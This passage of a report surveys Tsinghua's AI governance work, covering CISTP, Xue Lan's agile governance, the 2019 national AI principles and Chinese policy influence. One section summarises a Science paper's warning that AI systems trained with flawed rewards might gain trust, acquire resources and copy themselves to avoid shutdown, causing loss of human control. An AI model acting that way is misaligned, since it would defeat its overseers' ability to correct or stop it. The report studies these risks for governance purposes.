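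Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, raised a more technical objection in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*. They explained that CISTP called an AI paper highly cited if it was in the top 1% of all computer science papers. Under this rule, changes in other branches of computer science can affect the number of highly cited AI papers. If researchers cite fewer papers on databases, for instance, more AI papers may reach the top 1% without having become any better. Cady and Etzioni added that they were unsure how CISTP had done the analysis and so could not draw firm conclusions from it.

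Cady and Etzioni compared AI papers only with other AI papers and got a less favourable result for China. In 2018 the United States produced 29% of the most-cited 10% of AI papers and China 26.5%. They expected China to pass the United States in this group by 2020, and in the top 1% by 2025, based on the trend over the previous five years. According to Chinese press accounts of CISTP's report, China already led in highly cited papers. Cady and Etzioni's method also had flaws, since it assigned institutions to countries by web address and could count a Chinese company with a ".com" address as American. But they agreed with CISTP that China was rising quickly.

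Castro and colleagues relied on the talent data despite these problems. The two measures that match CISTP's, total researchers and top researchers by h-index, accounted for 10 of the 100 points in their overall comparison. China finished second with 32.3 points, behind the United States with 44.2 and ahead of the European Union with 23.5. China came last in the talent category, with 2.1 points out of 15.

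The balance of AI researchers has changed a great deal since the 2018 report. China now has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, according to Digital Science figures in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. In CISTP's 2017 data, it had about a quarter as many as the United States and the European Union together. Digital Science may define a researcher differently from CISTP, so the two sets of figures cannot give a growth rate, but a difference in definition is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

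## Who does Tsinghua's AI governance work now, and what is CISTP's part in it?

Most of Tsinghua's work on AI governance since 2018 has come from people who help run CISTP but do this work under other titles. Xue Lan and Liang Zheng now lead newer bodies with their own partners and publications. AI publications under CISTP's name are hard to find after the 2018 report.

### The national committee and its principles

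Xue was advising the government on AI before that report came out. He sat on the Strategic Advisory Committee for the 2017 AI plan. The committee first met on 15 November 2017, and one member said its job was to give the government strategic guidance, particularly on developing the AI industry. Chinese media reported only one other event that the whole committee attended, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology.

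The national AI governance committee, which Xue chairs, deals with rules and ethics. The Ministry of Science and Technology set it up in March 2019 to research policy recommendations and look for areas of international cooperation, according to Xue's account in New America's *Translation* (2019). *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February instead. Five of the committee's seven original members came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two came from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii, so the industry helped write its own guidelines.

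The committee issued eight principles for "responsible AI" on 17 June 2019:

- **Harmony:** AI should serve human well-being, conform to human values and respect human rights.
- **Fairness:** developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
- **Inclusion:** AI should narrow regional gaps and help vulnerable groups adapt, without creating data monopolies.
- **Privacy:** people have a right to know about and choose how others use their data, and need a way to withdraw permission.
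- **Safety and control:** systems should become more transparent, reliable and controllable, and easier to audit.
- **Shared responsibility:** developers and users must obey the law, and users should learn about risks in advance.
- **Open collaboration:** countries should work towards a common framework while respecting each other's own principles.
- **Agile governance:** those who govern AI should find and fix problems promptly, keep improving their methods, and study the risks of more advanced AI.

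The wording differs slightly between versions. The English text on China Daily's website, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), calls for removing prejudice "as much as possible". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), made from the Chinese and hosted by Stanford University, has no such qualifier.

Few people would object to principles this general. The last one is the most interesting, because the committee was asking for research on the risks of more advanced AI three years before ChatGPT was released.

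In September 2021 the committee issued ethical norms that set out the principles in more detail. According to the Ministry of Science and Technology, the norms consist of six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation, notes that the committee specified no enforcement method or punishment. The OECD lists the norms as non-binding.

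Xue defended the norms as good for the industry. In an interview that Schwarzman College published, he said small problems that companies ignore can pile up until all of society opposes a technology and its development stalls. He described innovation and governance as two wheels that move AI forward together.

### I-AIIG and the Center for AI Governance

Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020 as a university-level institute, with Xue as its head. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, chairs its academic committee. I-AIIG studies the theory and policy of global AI governance and aims to provide "intellectual support for China's active engagement". So, like CISTP, it exists partly to help the state reach its goals. Its partners include Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the United Nations Development Programme.

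I-AIIG is most active abroad. According to its news pages, it held an official side event with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. It held another session in New York that September, during the UN General Assembly. At home, it is producing a series of studies on how China uses AI in education, finance, government services and transport. Liang also coordinates an AI ethics hub with a colleague from United Nations University.

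The Center for AI Governance is closer to CISTP, because SPPM houses both. Tsinghua University's *Center for AI Governance* (2024) describes it as a humanities and social science centre approved by Beijing's education commission. Six other Tsinghua schools and institutes support it, including those for law, education and AI. Its subjects include AI ethics, education and public attitudes, and it hopes to create a "Beijing School" of AI governance.

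The university's page on the centre gives no founding date or head, but Tsinghua SPPM named Liang as the centre's director in March 2024. The university also credits the centre on that page with proposing the Beijing AI Principles, whereas New America attributes the principles of that name, released in May 2019, to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The centre's members may have helped write them, but the university does not explain the connection.

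| Body | Began | Created or approved by | Xue Lan's post | Liang Zheng's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISTP | 2003 | Tsinghua, with the Ministry's support | Director | Deputy director |
| National AI governance committee | February or March 2019 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Chair | None listed |
| I-AIIG | April 2020 | Tsinghua | Dean | Vice dean |
| Center for AI Governance | By March 2024 | Beijing's education commission | None listed | Director |

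Tsinghua has not said why it created new bodies instead of expanding CISTP. One likely reason is that AI governance needs computer scientists and lawyers as well as policy researchers, and a new institute could bring in someone like Yao more easily. A name with "AI" and "international" in it probably also helps with foreign partners.

### What has CISTP published on AI since 2018?

CISTP's official page, dated April 2024, lists no research area on AI, leaves out the 2018 AI report, and mentions AI only in the list of Xue's posts. CISTP may still have been working on AI, because "science and technology policy" is broad enough to include it. But Tsinghua SPPM evidently did not consider AI important enough to the centre's identity to include it in the description of the centre's work.

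Xue and Liang have written a lot on the subject. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a 2024 draft report on global AI governance and China's approach to it, lists 20 items in its bibliography, 13 of which have Xue, Liang or both as authors. The bibliography gives no affiliations, so some of these papers may credit CISTP. The draft came from I-AIIG and the technology company Alibaba. Two employees of each wrote it, and Liang was one of the reviewers.

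More recent work follows the same pattern. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a paper on the international meetings that began in Britain in 2023, identifies Xue as dean of I-AIIG and of Schwarzman College. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists him as a contributor, with Tsinghua as his only affiliation. Zeng Yi, a founding member of the national committee, co-led that project.

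CISTP still appears in Liang's job titles. *China shaping AI governance mechanism* (Liang, 2025), a China Daily article, lists his posts at I-AIIG, the Center for AI Governance, CISTP and SPPM. The article is weak evidence of a CISTP project, since any of the four could have supported the work. On its website, I-AIIG treats CISTP as a separate organisation, listing it among outside links alongside government ministries.

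CISTP therefore most plausibly serves as an academic base. Xue and Liang developed their approach to technology policy there, and the centre may still support their research or students. Its public output on AI is too limited to establish a larger role.

### Agile governance

Xue's best-known idea about AI is "agile governance", the last of the committee's principles. It holds that regulators should start with flexible rules, watch what happens and revise the rules as the technology changes, because a law takes years to write while a new AI system can spread in months. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes agile governance as the dominant framework among Chinese academics.

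Xue developed a more detailed version with Jia Kai and Zhao Jing in 2024. They sorted AI risks into types and matched each type to regulatory tools. They argued that bureaucratic regulators have built-in limits when technology moves quickly, so a single procedure for every risk would work badly.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions, are an example. At a forum in Beijing in March 2026, Xue discussed OpenClaw, a popular agent tool that users can extend with add-ons called "skills". Researchers had found security problems in 36.8% of the 3,984 skills they examined. Xue wanted regulators, who had concentrated on the content that AI produces, to pay more attention to what agents do. According to a summary by the China Development Research Foundation (2026), which organised the forum, he proposed limiting agents' permissions, monitoring them throughout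 a task and making their actions traceable. He also called for clearer rules on who is responsible when an agent causes harm.

Liang takes a similar view of regulation. He told CGTN in 2024 that clear limits help the AI industry because companies face greater risks without them. He described large models as a "black box" that might act against people. He said AI may need compulsory restrictions, just as humans put a monkey in a zoo because they cannot explain to it what is good for it.

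The weakness of agile governance is that officials can loosen a flexible rule as easily as they can tighten it. In their 2024 draft, I-AIIG and Alibaba warned that regulators might treat possible risks as existing ones, and recommended an "agile" framework partly to avoid regulating too early. They also presented Alibaba's models as a case study of China's competitiveness. Alibaba has an interest in lighter regulation, so its part in writing the draft is a reason to read this advice sceptically.

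### Extreme risks

Xue has also supported much stricter measures. In May 2024 he was one of 25 experts who published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*. The lead authors were Yao and two other Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Tsinghua's notice about the article lists Xue's posts at Schwarzman College, SPPM and I-AIIG, and does not mention CISTP.

Bengio and his co-authors warned that companies were racing to build general-purpose AI systems that could pursue goals on their own. Training can give such a system the wrong goals, because the reward signal rarely captures everything the developers want. A capable system might then gain people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself to other computers to avoid being shut down. In the worst case, humans could permanently lose control and even become extinct. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of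 AI publications were about safety, and called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

They also wanted governments to set requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability and relax if progress slows. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their system keeps risks within acceptable limits, as aviation and medical device companies already do. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that a system lacks one.

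The *Science* article's proposal is compatible with agile governance, since the rules would still change with the technology. But it would remove some of the discretion that makes agile governance easy to weaken, because governments would decide in advance what to do at each level of capability instead of choosing a response after a problem appears.

Xue still regards loss of control as the most worrying risk. In a People's Daily interview that Pekingnology (2026) translated, he distinguished between loss of control, malicious use or misuse, and "systemic" risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. He said the first two had already begun to emerge, while systemic effects were only starting to appear because few societies had adopted AI on a large scale. He was particularly concerned about AI systems improving themselves without human engineers, which he said "must be avoided".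 When the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, he described the danger but did not answer the question.

In a 2026 speech, Xue compared today's language models to the engines of early cars (*Xue Lan on AI Governance*, 2026). Cars changed society only after governments built roads and introduced driving licences and traffic laws, and he thinks AI will need similar institutions. He gave the example of self-driving lorries in California, where officials considered the technology ready for motorways but expected drivers' unions to delay it. Xue is not generally pessimistic about AI, and he sees the Chinese public's positive attitude to it as an advantage.

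### Xue's proposals for global governance

In an October 2026 article, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The Current State and Opportunities of Global AI Governance"), Xue argued that the world has too many overlapping institutions and that none is both legitimate and effective. The United Nations has legitimacy but is slow to act, the AI summits can set an agenda but cannot bind anyone, and industry self-regulation is flexible but not accountable to the public.

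Xue's most practical proposal is mutual recognition of safety tests, in which governments would agree on testing methods and accept results from abroad. Countries currently test advanced models by different methods, so they cannot check one another's conclusions about the same model. Xue suggested starting this work in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. He thinks countries agree more on testing than on any other area, and that its politics are fairly manageable.

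Xue also proposed that China and the United States notify each other of risks from frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. He expected this to be a priority in the first round of the two governments' new AI talks, and described it as a technical, non-political way to build basic trust.

That seems optimistic. Xue himself pointed out that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find serious software vulnerabilities on their own. A government that knows about such an ability may want to use it or keep it secret. Test results pose a similar problem, because countries would have to trust foreign testers or give them access to valuable models. Xue did not say which risks would trigger a notification or what would happen if a model failed a test. Still, both measures would be much easier to achieve than a general treaty on AI, and they would be useful even if the two countries agreed on little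 else.

Another problem is that Xue criticised the growing number of institutions and then welcomed a new one. His answer is a division of labour in which the UN would concentrate on jobs such as helping poorer countries use AI, technical bodies would handle standards, and the major powers would discuss the most sensitive issues. He acknowledged that this would only make things worse without rules for how one body adopts another's decisions, but he left others to write those rules.

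The article is also strongly partisan. It describes fragmentation persuasively but gives a one-sided account of who caused it. Xue accused technologically leading countries, clearly meaning the United States, of using the language of governance to disguise restrictions on technology. He praised Xi Jinping's proposals at length and did not criticise China's own policies.

### Influence on Chinese policy

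The evidence of influence is strongest for Xue himself. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call him "an important external adviser" to the State Council. They also count him among the "policy entrepreneurs" who promoted and built support for the idea of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

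Xue's circle may also have influenced Xi. In 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session on AI that the risks were "unprecedented" and suggested systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. An anonymous analyst writing for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, found his remarks much more specific than earlier official statements and close to documents CnAISDA had circulated in Paris. The analyst saw Yao and Xue's thinking in the remarks. Singer and colleagues also thought the group might be influencing China's leaders.

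Similar wording suggests influence but doesn't show who influenced whom. CnAISDA includes research bodies under a government ministry, so its documents may have reflected ideas officials already held. Experts also borrow from leaders, and Xue's October 2026 article repeats Xi's list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word.

Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and had not yet led to strict safety testing of Chinese models. They suspected that the government supported it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the US-China summit of May 2026, Sheehan wrote that Xue and Yao had "quite significant roles" in AI testing and policy, but found it unclear whether CnAISDA had any power beyond that of its members.

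The national committee has no power to make rules, but according to Sheehan, the principles and ethical norms from the Ministry's expert committees have continued to shape the language of major documents, including the Global AI Governance Initiative that China announced in 2023. The Ministry itself has become less involved in domestic AI regulation since the government restructured it in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has written most of the binding rules, and the main economic planning agency coordinates AI policy.

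Those binding rules have also had different priorities from Xue's. For years they dealt mainly with content that the authorities considered politically harmful. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy only recently, and through non-binding documents. This may be changing. Sheehan reports that in 2025 bodies under the Cyberspace Administration published a framework that covers loss of human control and now guides new technical standards. These developments fit what Xue has long recommended, though many other Chinese experts have asked for the same things.

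CISTP's own influence on AI policy is much harder to detect. SPPM does not connect its claims about the centre's influence to AI, and none of these outside analysts credits CISTP with an AI rule or proposal. The 2018 report's advice on global governance is also weak evidence of influence, because the State Council had already adopted that aim.
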